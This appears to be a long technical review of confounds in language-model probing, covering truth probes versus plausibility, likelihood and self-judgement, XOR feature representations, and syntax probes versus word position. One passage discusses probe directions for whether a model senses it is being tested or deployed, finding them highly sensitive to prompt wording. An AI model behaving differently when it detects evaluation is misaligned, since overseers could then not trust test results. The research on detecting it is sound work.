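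This compares separate classifiers, so combining the activations with the question features could still improve prediction. The result also doesn't hold for all models. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the probe's lead in predicting correctness was 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B.

All 147 refusals were on newer questions, so Kazei compared them only with wrong answers to newer questions. Under this stricter control, the refusal signal remained and the lead grew. The probe seems to detect how the model is about to begin its reply, since almost all refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff".

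### When the network also represents a combination

Holding a confound constant can fail even if the confound is unrelated to the target in the training data. The network may represent the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. If truth t and plausibility n are coded as +1 or −1, the product tn carries the same information as their XOR.

Suppose the activations contain truth (t), plausibility (n) and their product (tn) at equal strength and at right angles to each other, where t and n are each 1 or −1. If all training statements are plausible, n is always 1, so tn equals t. A difference-of-means probe then weights t and tn equally, and its score is t + tn. For an implausible statement, n is −1 and the score is t − t = 0, whether the statement is true or false. The probe's accuracy therefore falls from perfect on plausible statements to chance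 on implausible ones, although it gives no weight to n.

Marks (2024) sets out this argument in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* Marks had doubted that networks would represent such combinations at all, but experiments with LLaMA-2-13B showed that they do. In one experiment, each input was random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" was present, though the model had no obvious use for this information. In another, statements about cities began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and some contained "not". A probe for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was again nearly perfect. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe's accuracy no longer exceeded the 75% that a linear probe can reach from the two features alone.

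If all features and combinations were equally strong, probes would almost never work on new kinds of data, yet they often do. In the same experiments, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, although transfer from ordinary to negated statements was worse. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that basic features are probably more prominent in the activations than their combinations. If tn is half as strong as t, the probe's score is 1.25t on plausible statements and 0.75t on implausible ones, so it still classifies the implausible ones correctly, but by a smaller margin. The probe would then fail only if there were also noise or other interference.

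In the toy network in *Compressed Computation* (2025), for example, reading the XOR of two features requires weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading one of them, so a probe with a penalty on large weights favours that feature over the XOR.

A balanced factorial design removes the problem for the two concepts it balances, because their combination, tn, is then uncorrelated with t. But truth also combines with topic, language and length, and fully balancing ten yes-or-no features would take 1,024 kinds of statement. Marks thought that adding data to control for arbitrary combinations was impractical. Shah expected combinations of three or more features to be much less common, which would make the problem smaller, but the exchange did not establish how quickly combinations become rarer as they include more features.

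### One concept, many prompts

Most designs also hold the wording of the prompt constant. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) crosses six ways of telling a model that it is being tested with six ways of telling it that it is in ordinary use. All 36 pairs surround the same task text, and each produces its own difference-of-means direction.

Two directions computed from the same pair of wordings, but from different halves of the tasks, were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37. The 36 directions had something in common, but the wording accounted for most of the variation between them.

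The wording also affected comparisons between models. Two published studies disagree about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël measured the correlation between the probe's score and model size across four sizes of Qwen2.5, and found that it ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. Of these correlations, 21 were positive and 15 were negative, so a researcher who used only one wording could report either trend.

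Noël measured how reliably such scores rank models, using a formula from psychological testing:

reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mw/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(kn))

Here k is the number of wordings and n is the number of sets of test items. V_m is the variance due to real differences between models, V_mw and V_mi are the variances from models responding differently to wordings and to items, and V_r is the remaining variance. With one wording and one set of items, reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates come from four models. Reliability differed in two other model families but was at most 0.263.

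The test set had a format confound as well. A classifier that only counted words separated the evaluation prompts from the deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also recomputed a published direction after randomly swapping the labels within its training pairs, which removes any consistent link to evaluation. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Each score is the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at any layer.

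### Confounds that nobody has listed

Researchers can only balance concepts they have thought of and labelled. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting image classifiers, and all but one needed labels for the confound. Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples of the target concept does not balance the concepts researchers have missed. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes trained on such data often classify accurately while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with the target concept.

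Testing on data from another source can reveal an unlisted confound. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to grade the language proficiency of learners' texts. The probes did worse on new collections of texts, and the study attributes the drop to their reliance on topic and language. A drop like this shows that something is wrong, but identifying the cause takes further tests.

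Researchers can sometimes find conflict cases without knowing the confound. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, starts from a fully trained image classifier that has learned a shortcut. The classifier handles most images with the same rule but has fitted the conflict cases one by one, so a small fixed change to the input flips its answers far more often on conflict cases than on other images. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species' habitat, Kumar used the detected cases to rebalance the training data. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved with correct labels for the combinations. The method works only if the dataset contains some conflict cases, so it could not have helped with Jayabahu's ally conversations, which contain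 none.

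## Do syntactic probes read syntax or word position?

A syntax probe may detect word position instead of syntax, much as a truth probe may detect plausibility, because English subjects usually come before objects and grammatically related words are usually close together. But position is easier to study than plausibility, because researchers can measure it exactly and change it by rewriting the sentence.

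### Dependency trees and the structural probe

Linguists often describe a sentence as a dependency tree, in which every word except one depends on another word, called its head. "The onion that the chef chopped burned" has six such links:

| Link | Linear distance (words) |
|---|---|
| The – onion | 1 |
| the – chef | 1 |
| chef – chopped | 1 |
| that – chopped | 3 |
| onion – chopped | 4 |
| onion – burned | 5 |

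Linear distance is how many positions apart two words are in the sentence, and tree distance is how many links separate them in the syntax tree. "Onion" and "burned" are five words apart but one link apart, while "chopped" and "burned" are adjacent but two links apart.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether activations encode whole trees. Their structural probe is a matrix B that maps each word's activations h to a new point. Training adjusts B so that squared distances between points approximate tree distances:

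‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The loss is the average absolute difference between the two sides, over all pairs of words in a sentence. The researcher then builds the minimum spanning tree by linking the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The score is the share of real links that appear in this tree, ignoring their direction and grammatical type.

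Squared distances fit trees well. Suppose each link in a tree has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and crossing a link means moving one unit in its direction. Two words three links apart are then separated by three perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras their squared distance is 3.

The same construction works for word order. If each step from one word to the next has its own direction, the squared distance between two words equals the number of steps between them, and the spanning tree connects each word to the next. A structural probe can therefore fit position as easily as syntax.

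### How many links does a chain get right?

In the onion sentence, a chain that links each word to the next finds three of the six links. It does about as well on newspaper text, where Hewitt and Manning compared it with their probe:

| Input | Links found |
|---|---|
| Chain of neighbours, no probe | 48.9% |
| ELMo's input layer (single words, no positions) | 26.8% |
| The same input passed through an untrained network | 59.8% |
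| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network combines information from neighbouring words using random weights. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees recovered from it were mostly chains of adjacent words with simple changes. BERT-large scores 22.7 percentage points higher than this baseline, and that difference is better evidence of learned syntax than its 82.5% score alone.

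An average score also doesn't show which links the probe finds. Half of all links join neighbouring words, so a probe could score well by getting nearly all of those right while missing many of the longer ones.

### Varying distance, depth and predictability

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested this with structural probes on three models: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They trained the probes on ordinary English sentences and tested them on 80,000 artificial ones, which let them vary three properties separately:

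- **Linear distance.** Adverbs separate the subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", without adding another noun.
- **Depth.** Clauses nest inside each other, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost subject and verb ("fox protects") stay next to each other however many clauses surround them.
- **Surprisal.** This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word, so it measures how unexpected the word is.

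A distance of three words was enough to lower the probes' accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4. Greater depth also lowered it, while surprisal had little effect. The same pattern appeared in natural text, but the probes still did far better there than a baseline that used only linear distance plus random noise.

A probe that reads only position would not produce these results. It would link all neighbours and nothing else, so its accuracy would fall from 1 to 0 once a single word separated the subject from the verb. It would also link "fox" to "protects" every time, whereas the real probes did so less often at greater depth.

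But position does seem to influence the probes. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", they tended to link the verb to both nouns. A tree cannot contain loops, so the extra link between "cat" and "moves" rules out the correct link between "mouse" and "cat". This error was more common when both nouns were singular or both plural, so proximity is probably not the only cause. A noun that matches the verb in number is a better candidate for its subject.

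Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several reasons for the bias towards short distances. Most links in the training data join neighbouring words, so the probe may learn to favour them. The model may also encode long links less accurately, or in a way that a linear map can't recover. We can't tell from the accuracy at each distance whether the probe is biased or the model represents long links poorly.

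### Which links do probes find?

*Representation of syntax in LLMs* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) measured probe accuracy separately for 42 types of syntactic link in five models. Probes did best on set phrases such as "up to" and on the auxiliary verbs of passives, as in "was chopped". They did worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them".

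Frequency doesn't explain the difference. The training text contained 7,448 links to passive auxiliaries, on which the probes did very well, and 6,210 to adverbial clauses like the one about the cookies, on which they did poorly.

Two properties predicted much of the variation between types. One was linear distance, measured as the average of its logarithm. In BERT-base, doubling a link type's typical distance lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points, with the other predictors held constant. The other was the diversity of the heads:

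H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z_xy p(y)

Here p(x) is how often word x is the head in this type of link, and Z_xy is the similarity between words x and y, from 0 to 1. If two heads are equally common, the diversity is 1 bit when they are unrelated, 0.42 bits when their similarity is 0.5, and zero when they are interchangeable. Each additional bit of diversity lowered accuracy by about 8 points.

These predictors, together with a term for how much the distances vary within a type, explained 74% of the variation in BERT-base and 61% to 75% in the other models. The effect of head diversity suggests that probes depend on the particular words as well as on distance.

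This regression compares types of link, so it does not show that distance causes the errors. Links between clauses are long, but they may also be harder for other reasons. The effect of distance differs between types. For clausal complements, such as "needs" in "I think he needs cookies", accuracy in BERT-base hardly changed with distance, although these links covered the widest range of distances. A general preference for nearby words would have lowered accuracy for the longer links.

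Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a RoBERTa model that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. The probe found only 9.3% of links at the best layer, compared with 81.5% in BERT-base, and distance no longer predicted accuracy. Knowing which words tend to occur in the same sentence is therefore not enough to recover the trees.

But this control does not separate syntax from position, because shuffling removes both. A random tree over n words contains on average 2/n of the real links, or 9.1% for a 22-word sentence. The probe on the shuffled model scored 9.3%, about as well as random guessing and far worse than the chain. If it had recovered the chain but not the tree, this would have shown that the shuffled model still represented position but not syntax. It recovered neither, so the gap between 9.3% and 81.5% may come from learning syntax, word order, or both.

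### Same positions, different syntax

A more direct test keeps the words' positions fixed and changes the grammar around them. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) compares questions such as "What did she see him eat?" and "What did she think he ate?". In both questions, the inner subject is the fifth word, its verb is the sixth, and a single dependency link joins them. A structural probe that reads only linear distance, or only the tree distance it was trained on, should place the two words equally far apart in both questions.

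In all 13 models tested, from four families, the probe distance between the words was smaller in the second question at most layers. The difference was typically 0.1 to 0.3, compared with an average probe distance of about 2 to 3. Chen and Chin attribute this difference to the finite clause "he ate" forming a unit, which "him eat" does not.

The second question also has a tensed verb and a different form of the pronoun, so the probe may be responding to these instead. To control for this, Chen and Chin kept the question the same but replaced the activations of its main verb with those from another question. For example, they could replace the activations of "expect" in "What did she expect him to eat?" with those of "think". In 8 of 13 models, this changed the probe distances in all the directions they had predicted. The words and their positions stayed the same, so neither can account for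 the change. The test shows that altering one representation changes others, but not whether the model uses this structure when it writes.

### Subjects and objects

Other probes predict a noun's grammatical role instead of the whole tree. In "The chef chopped the onion", a reader can guess the subject from the words alone, since chefs chop onions. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) therefore tested probes on sentences where this guess is wrong.

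For each layer of BERT and GPT-2, they trained a probe, a small neural network, on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary text. They trained another probe on the models' word vectors before context or position was added, and counted a test noun as typical if this probe predicted its role correctly.

On typical nouns, the probes were accurate at every layer. On atypical nouns, they mostly predicted the word's usual role in the early layers and became accurate only in later layers. Because most nouns are typical, average accuracy was high at every layer and hid this change.

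Papadimitriou and colleagues then swapped the subject and object of natural sentences, producing pairs like "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, so a probe cannot tell them apart by vocabulary. In later layers, the role probes classified the nouns correctly in both. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023), which reanalysed the natural sentences using interpretable features of word meaning, reports that the set contains 486 of them.

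Swapping the subject and object nouns separates grammatical role from word meaning, but not from position. The subject comes before the verb and the object after it in both sentences, so a probe that uses only word order would also get both right.

Papadimitriou and colleagues checked whether probes rely on word position by training and testing them on scrambled sentences in which no word moved more than two places. Words near the start of a long sentence stayed near the start, but accuracy on atypical nouns fell to about chance. The researchers concluded that a word's approximate position is not enough to recover its role.

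That conclusion holds for general position, but scrambling also changes the order of the nouns and the verb. Under the same rule, "The onion chopped the chef" can become "The chopped chef onion the", with both nouns after the verb and in reverse order. So a probe that reads whether a noun comes before or after its verb should fail on scrambled sentences too.

*Open Sesame* (Lin, Tan and Frank, 2019) trained probes to identify a word's position in the sentence, from second to ninth. In BERT-base, accuracy was almost perfect in layers 1 to 3 and fell sharply from layer 4 onwards, especially for later positions. Absolute position is therefore easiest to read in the layers where role probes still fail on atypical nouns, so it can't be what makes those probes succeed in later layers. This argument doesn't rule out a word's order relative to its verb, which may take several layers to represent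 because the network must combine information from two words.

### Conflict cases for position

Object relative clauses break the link between role and order. In "the onion that the chef chopped", the object comes first and the subject second. Combining them with swapped nouns gives a factorial design for word meaning and position:

| Phrase | Subject of "chopped" | Guess from meaning | Guess from order (first noun) |
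|---|---|---|---|
| the chef chopped the onion | chef | chef | chef |
| the onion chopped the chef | onion | chef | onion |
| the onion that the chef chopped | chef | chef | onion |
| the chef that the onion chopped | onion | chef | chef |

A probe that relies on meaning fails on the second and fourth phrases, and one that relies on noun order fails on the last two.

A probe could still get all four right by choosing the noun immediately before the verb. Longer phrases such as "the onion that the chef near the waiters chopped" would expose this rule, because the subject of "chopped" is "chef" but the noun just before it is "waiters". *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) tests models' predictions on object relatives for a similar reason. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", the form of "swims" depends on "farmer", although "parents" is closer.

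The labels also need care, because treebanks (collections of sentences with annotated trees) usually mark "that" rather than "onion" as the object of "chopped". They label "onion" by its role in the larger sentence, so it is a subject in "The onion that the chef chopped burned". Placing the phrase after another verb, as in "The waiter ate the onion that the chef chopped", removes the ambiguity by making "onion" the object of both verbs.

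Passives separate grammatical role from agency (who performs the action). In "The onion was chopped by the chef", the onion is the subject, but the chef performs the action. *Deep Subjecthood* (2021) found that role probes on multilingual BERT did not clearly classify most passive subjects as either subjects or objects. Passive subjects in English normally come before the verb, so a probe that relied only on word order would classify them as subjects. The result suggests that role probes are also sensitive to agency, which is another confound for a study of syntax.

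Lin and colleagues used other kinds of conflict case to test position directly. One task was to find the main auxiliary verb, such as "will" in "the cat will sleep". In every training sentence this was also the first auxiliary, so the labels fitted both rules, as in Jayabahu's ally conversations. In the test sentences, another auxiliary came before the main one, as in "the cat that can meow will sleep".

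A second task was to find the subject noun, which was always the first noun in training. The test used compounds ("the queen bee can sting") and possessives ("the queen's bee can sting"), where the first noun is "queen" but the subject is "bee". Each task had 40,000 training sentences and 10,000 conflict cases:

| Conflict cases | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Main auxiliary | Nearly perfect in layers 4 to 11 | Above 85% after layer 5 |
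| Subject in a compound | Nearly perfect in later layers | Below 50% |
| Subject after a possessive | Poor | Poor |

The auxiliary result is good evidence of syntactic information, since a probe that had learned to choose the first auxiliary would fail on every test sentence. However, in almost all of its errors the probe did choose the first auxiliary, so position still had some influence.

The results for subjects are mixed. Lin and colleagues could not explain why BERT-large did so badly on compounds, where the noun it wrongly picked was the object, not the first noun. For possessives, they suggest that the model may confuse the "'s" in "queen's" with the one in "she's sleeping", which would make "queen" look like a subject. A probe trained on some compounds and possessives might do much better, so these errors don't show that BERT lacks the relevant syntax.

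### Nonsense words

Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) used a similar idea to test whether probes rely on meaning. It replaced many of the words in ordinary sentences with invented ones that had the same part of speech and grammatical endings. The trees and word positions stayed the same, so a probe that read only syntax should have done equally well on the altered sentences.

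They tested large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with two probes trained on normal text. One, a perceptron probe, learns distances that produce the correct spanning tree. The share of links it found was on average 15.4 percentage points lower on the nonsense sentences than on normal text, although with BERT it still beat a baseline that combined word vectors with positions by 20.4 points.

The other was the structural probe, which they scored by the rank correlation between predicted and actual tree distances. They compared it with two baselines that ignore the words, the chain and the most typical tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over the typical tree fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the chain's 0.584.

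Replacing real words with invented ones removes clues from meaning but leaves word positions unchanged, so a probe that relies on position keeps that part of its score. Only the baselines control for position here. For GPT-2, they show that the structural probe's remaining score is no better than position alone would give.

The drop may also have occurred because the models had never seen the invented words and so represented the sentences poorly. For this reason, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about the models' syntactic knowledge. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that surprisal hardly mattered, but their sentences used real words that were unexpected in context, not invented ones.

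*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) provides meaningless sentences in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, and uses language-specific rules to keep them grammatical. Structural probes did worse on these sentences too. The drop was larger for models that predict the next word than for models like BERT, which fill in missing words using context from both sides. It was also larger for finding links between words than for naming the type of link.

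### Do syntax and position use the same dimensions?

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, examined the overlap between syntax and position inside the activations. Any matrix B can be written as UDVᵀ, where V and U are rotations (possibly with reflections) and D stretches or shrinks each dimension separately. U does not affect distances, so a structural probe only needs a rotation Vᵀ followed by one scaling factor per dimension:

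‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² = ‖d ⊙ Vᵀ(h_i − h_j)‖²

Here d is the list of scaling factors and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes for several tasks together, with one shared rotation but separate scaling factors for each task. They count a dimension as used for a task if its factor for that task is not close to zero, so they can compare the tasks dimension by dimension.

The tasks were to predict tree distance, linear distance, distance between word meanings in the dictionary WordNet, and distance in randomly generated trees. They also trained versions for a word's depth in each structure. At layer 16 of BERT-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, tree distance used 126 dimensions. The table shows how many of them the other distance tasks also used, and how many they would share if each task chose its dimensions at random:

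| Other task | Dimensions used | Shared with tree distance | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear distance | 70 | 23 | 8.6 |
| Word meaning | 131 | 0 | 16.1 |
| Random trees | 262 | 30 | 32.2 |

Syntax and position share nearly three times as many dimensions as expected by chance, while syntax and word meaning share none. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that syntax overlaps with position because the relative position of words often indicates which ones are linked. Still, 103 of the 126 syntactic dimensions are not used for linear distance.

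Separate dimensions can still carry correlated information. In the running example, truth and plausibility lie at right angles in the activations but have a correlation of 0.8 across the statements. The 103 dimensions could likewise vary with linear distance in ordinary sentences. Zero overlap with word meaning is also consistent with the nonsense-word results, because WordNet distances capture only one aspect of meaning, which doesn't include a word's usual grammatical role.

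### Conditioning on linear distance

Conditional probing could measure how much the activations add to linear distance. For every pair of words in a sentence, the target would be whether a link joins them. The baseline would predict this from the linear distance k alone, and the second probe would add a structural term:

Baseline: P(linked) = σ(a_k)

With activations: P(linked) = σ(a_k − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²)

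The baseline has a separate number a_k for each distance, so it can fit any relationship between distance and links. Researchers can also count distances without error, which avoids the false gains from mislabelled plausibility.

The chain's score gives a rough idea of how much word position leaves unexplained. A 22-word sentence has 21 links, 21 pairs of neighbouring words and 231 pairs of words overall. If the chain finds 48.9% of the links, then 48.9% of neighbouring pairs are linked, so whether two neighbours are linked is almost a coin toss. About 5% of the other 210 pairs are linked. Without position, the uncertainty about whether a pair is linked is 0.44 bits. Knowing whether the words are neighbours lowers it to 0.36 bits, and knowing their exact distance would lower it further.

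Even this simple baseline leaves most of the uncertainty, so the activations could still add a lot of information. Neighbouring words are a particularly useful test because position gives almost no information about which of them are linked. Vigneaux and colleagues report accuracy by distance only for real links, so their results cannot show how often a probe wrongly links neighbours.

Outperforming a baseline that uses only word distance would not show that a probe reads syntax, because the words themselves also help predict which pairs are linked. For example, an article followed by a noun is nearly always linked to it. The baseline should also include both words' parts of speech and their order. Researchers could then repeat the test on nonsense sentences to check whether meaning explains the remaining gain.

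Grammatical role is less suited to conditioning. In ordinary English, whether a noun comes before or after its verb almost determines whether it is the subject or the object, so the activations can add little information beyond word order. Training and testing on enough object relatives, with typical and swapped nouns, would be more informative.

The existing evidence is enough to reject the idea that structural probes read only position. The probes find many syntactic links that a chain of adjacent words misses, and the distances they predict change with grammar even when word positions stay the same. But position and word choice also affect their scores, so a high score on ordinary text overstates how much syntax they recover. The sentences with swapped subjects and objects show that later layers can override a word's usual role, but they do not establish whether the probe reads the role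 itself or the noun's order relative to the verb.

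## Do truth probes read truth, likelihood or the model's own judgement?

A syntax probe has one obvious rival explanation, word position. A truth probe has at least four, and most of them are harder to measure. Instead of truth, the probe may follow the text's likelihood, its plausibility to people, common opinion, or the model's self-judgement, which is whether the model, asked afterwards, says that its own answer is correct. All four usually agree with truth, but each has its own conflict cases:

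| Concept | How to measure it | A conflict with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The probability the model assigns to the text | "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is true but unlikely |
| Plausibility to people | Ratings from readers who do not check | "Male platypuses are venomous" is true but surprising |
| Common opinion | A survey of what people believe | "Humans have exactly five senses" is false but widely believed |
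| Self-judgement | The model's yes or no when asked about its answer | "14 × 14 = 197" is false, but a model may endorse it |

Plausibility and common opinion can also differ from each other. "Lowe's has its headquarters in Ohio" sounds plausible, but most people have no opinion about where the American hardware chain has its offices. (It is in North Carolina.)

### Likelihood and negated statements

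Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but often leaves the most likely ending unchanged. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country, although that ending makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark used negation to build datasets in which likelihood points the wrong way. The table gives the correlation between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement. The last column shows how well log-probability alone would detect truth if it were normally distributed, with the same variance for true and false statements:

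| Dataset | Example of a true statement | Correlation with truth | AUROC of likelihood alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Paris is not in Japan" | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'" | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Negated Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" | −0.89 | 0.00 |

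A probe that read only likelihood would do almost perfectly on the affirmative statements and rank the negated ones nearly backwards. Training on cities and negated cities together makes likelihood far less useful to the probe, because likelihood correlates positively with truth in the first set and negatively in the second. When Marks and Tegmark added the negated cities to the training data, the probes improved mainly on the negated Spanish statements, where likelihood is almost completely reversed relative to truth. Their probes trained on number comparisons also classified over 95% of the affirmative Spanish statements correctly, but this is weaker evidence that the probes read more than likelihood, because likelihood alone would also score well on those statements.

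They also trained probes on likelihood, using the non-factual text described earlier, and measured how well these probes detect truth. Each of the 10,000 training passages ended in either LLaMA-13B's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The probes did well on the affirmative Spanish statements but worse than chance on datasets where likelihood and truth were negatively correlated. Truth probes must therefore use something besides likelihood. The comparison isn't exact, because the activations may represent the likelihood of one token at the end of a random text differently from the likelihood of a short factual statement.

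What a probe finds also depends on the layer and the model. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements about cities is roughly opposite to the direction for negated versions of those statements. The two directions are at right angles in somewhat later layers and eventually align. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like "close association". Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" also separate along opposite directions in the 13B model, but along a common direction in the 70B model.

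None of this separates truth from what people believe. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

### When the wording becomes unfamiliar

Likelihood can matter even if a probe's score doesn't follow it, because a model may represent truth clearly only in sentences that resemble its training text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this with ten models from four families and statements from four datasets. They changed the wording but not the meaning, by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating the statements into French and Spanish, or reordering clauses in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated statements, which reverses the correct label. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity:

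PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occurred in those data.

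Most earlier studies trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another, so a poor result could have come from the probe rather than the model. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version. They used a linear probe, a small neural network, and a probe-free method that asks the model directly and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false". With Llama 3.1 8B, all three scored an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording, and all three got worse as perplexity rose.

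The neural-network probe's scores fell most steeply on the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and hardly at all on Gemma-3 4B (standardised slopes of −1.53 and −0.07). Scores were higher when the test included only exam questions that the model answers correctly, but they still fell at least as steeply.

These results don't show that probes read likelihood. In the cities dataset, likelihood is a confound because true statements are more likely than false ones. Typos make both kinds less likely, so the lower likelihood does not by itself help or mislead a probe. Unfamiliar wording seems to weaken the signal the probe detects. Some of the damage may also come from lost information, since a typo can make a name or number unreadable.

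Perplexity cannot fully explain the decline, because translation lowered the AUROC markedly without raising perplexity. The decline still makes a probe's failure on unlikely truths hard to interpret. The probe may have been tracking likelihood, or the model may have represented the truth of these statements too weakly for any probe to detect.

### How a truth direction can arise without style cues

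In ordinary text, truth correlates with style. For example, encyclopedias are more accurate than casual posts and use different words. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would still represent truth without such cues.

One proposal is that language models learn to detect falsehoods because falsehoods tend to occur together, so detecting one helps to predict the next. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 2.09% of mentioned events as certainly false. Among pairs of events from the same article, both were false in 0.090% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

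To test the idea, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences of two subjects and two attributes, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In a fraction ρ of the sequences, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are random. No style distinguishes the two kinds, and no single word reveals which kind a sequence is. But a model that has memorised the correct pairs can check the first pair and use the result to predict the second attribute. With many possible attributes, this saves

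H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per sequence, which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even in the 99% case, a linear truth direction emerged. The model memorised the correct pairs within the first 1,000 training steps, while the truth direction appeared much later, after about 7,500.

A simplified version of the network shows how the direction works. Let x be the first subject and y the attribute that follows it. Let y\* be the correct attribute for x, and x\* the subject to which y really belongs. If all the learned weights are 1, the network adds up

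ζ = e(x\*) − e(x) + u(y\*) − u(y)

where e and u give each subject and attribute its own vector, at right angles to all the others. If the pair is correct, x\* = x and y\* = y, so everything cancels and ζ is zero. If the pair is wrong, four separate vectors remain and ζ has a length of 2.

A linear probe cannot read length directly, but the network next divides its whole activation vector by that vector's length, which shrinks every component more in false sequences than in true ones. In the simplest case, the component that marks the word's position becomes 0.71 in true sequences and 0.58 in false ones, and a linear probe can read this difference. In the trained one-layer models too, truth became linearly separable only after this normalisation.

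The toy model controls for style and for the frequency of single words, but not for the frequency of word pairs. In it, the true attribute is the one that usually follows a subject. With 512 attributes and 99% true sequences, the correct attribute follows its subject about 50,000 times as often as any particular wrong one. The truth direction could therefore just as well represent agreement with the training text. If most of the text repeated a misconception, the same mechanism would mark it as true.

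A probe can read the direction at the second subject, before the second attribute has appeared, so at that point the direction indicates whether the text so far is reliable rather than whether the current statement is true. Context also affects Llama-3-8B's predictions. When Ravfogel and colleagues placed two false sentences before a factual one, the probability of the correct ending was 4.55 times lower than after two true sentences. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations tended to raise that probability again. A truth probe's score for a sentence may therefore depend on the sentences around it, and instructions to play a role can also change it.

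### Right answers a model rejects and wrong answers it endorses

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested truth against self-judgement, using answers that models had written themselves. After each answer, Lu asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This gives four kinds of answer:

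| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

Correctness and self-judgement conflict in B and C. A probe that tracks correctness should score B above C, and one that tracks self-judgement should do the reverse. Lu took the activations at the last token of the answer, before the follow-up question, so the probe could not simply detect the model's "Yes" or "No".

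The answers came from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. One set of questions required multi-step arithmetic, and the other asked who played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer, and drew one of each to form a pair. The main analysis included only pairs where the model was confident about both answers, giving "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each.

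From the average activations μ of the four groups, Lu computed a direction for each concept:

W_self = ½ [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W_correct = ½ [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

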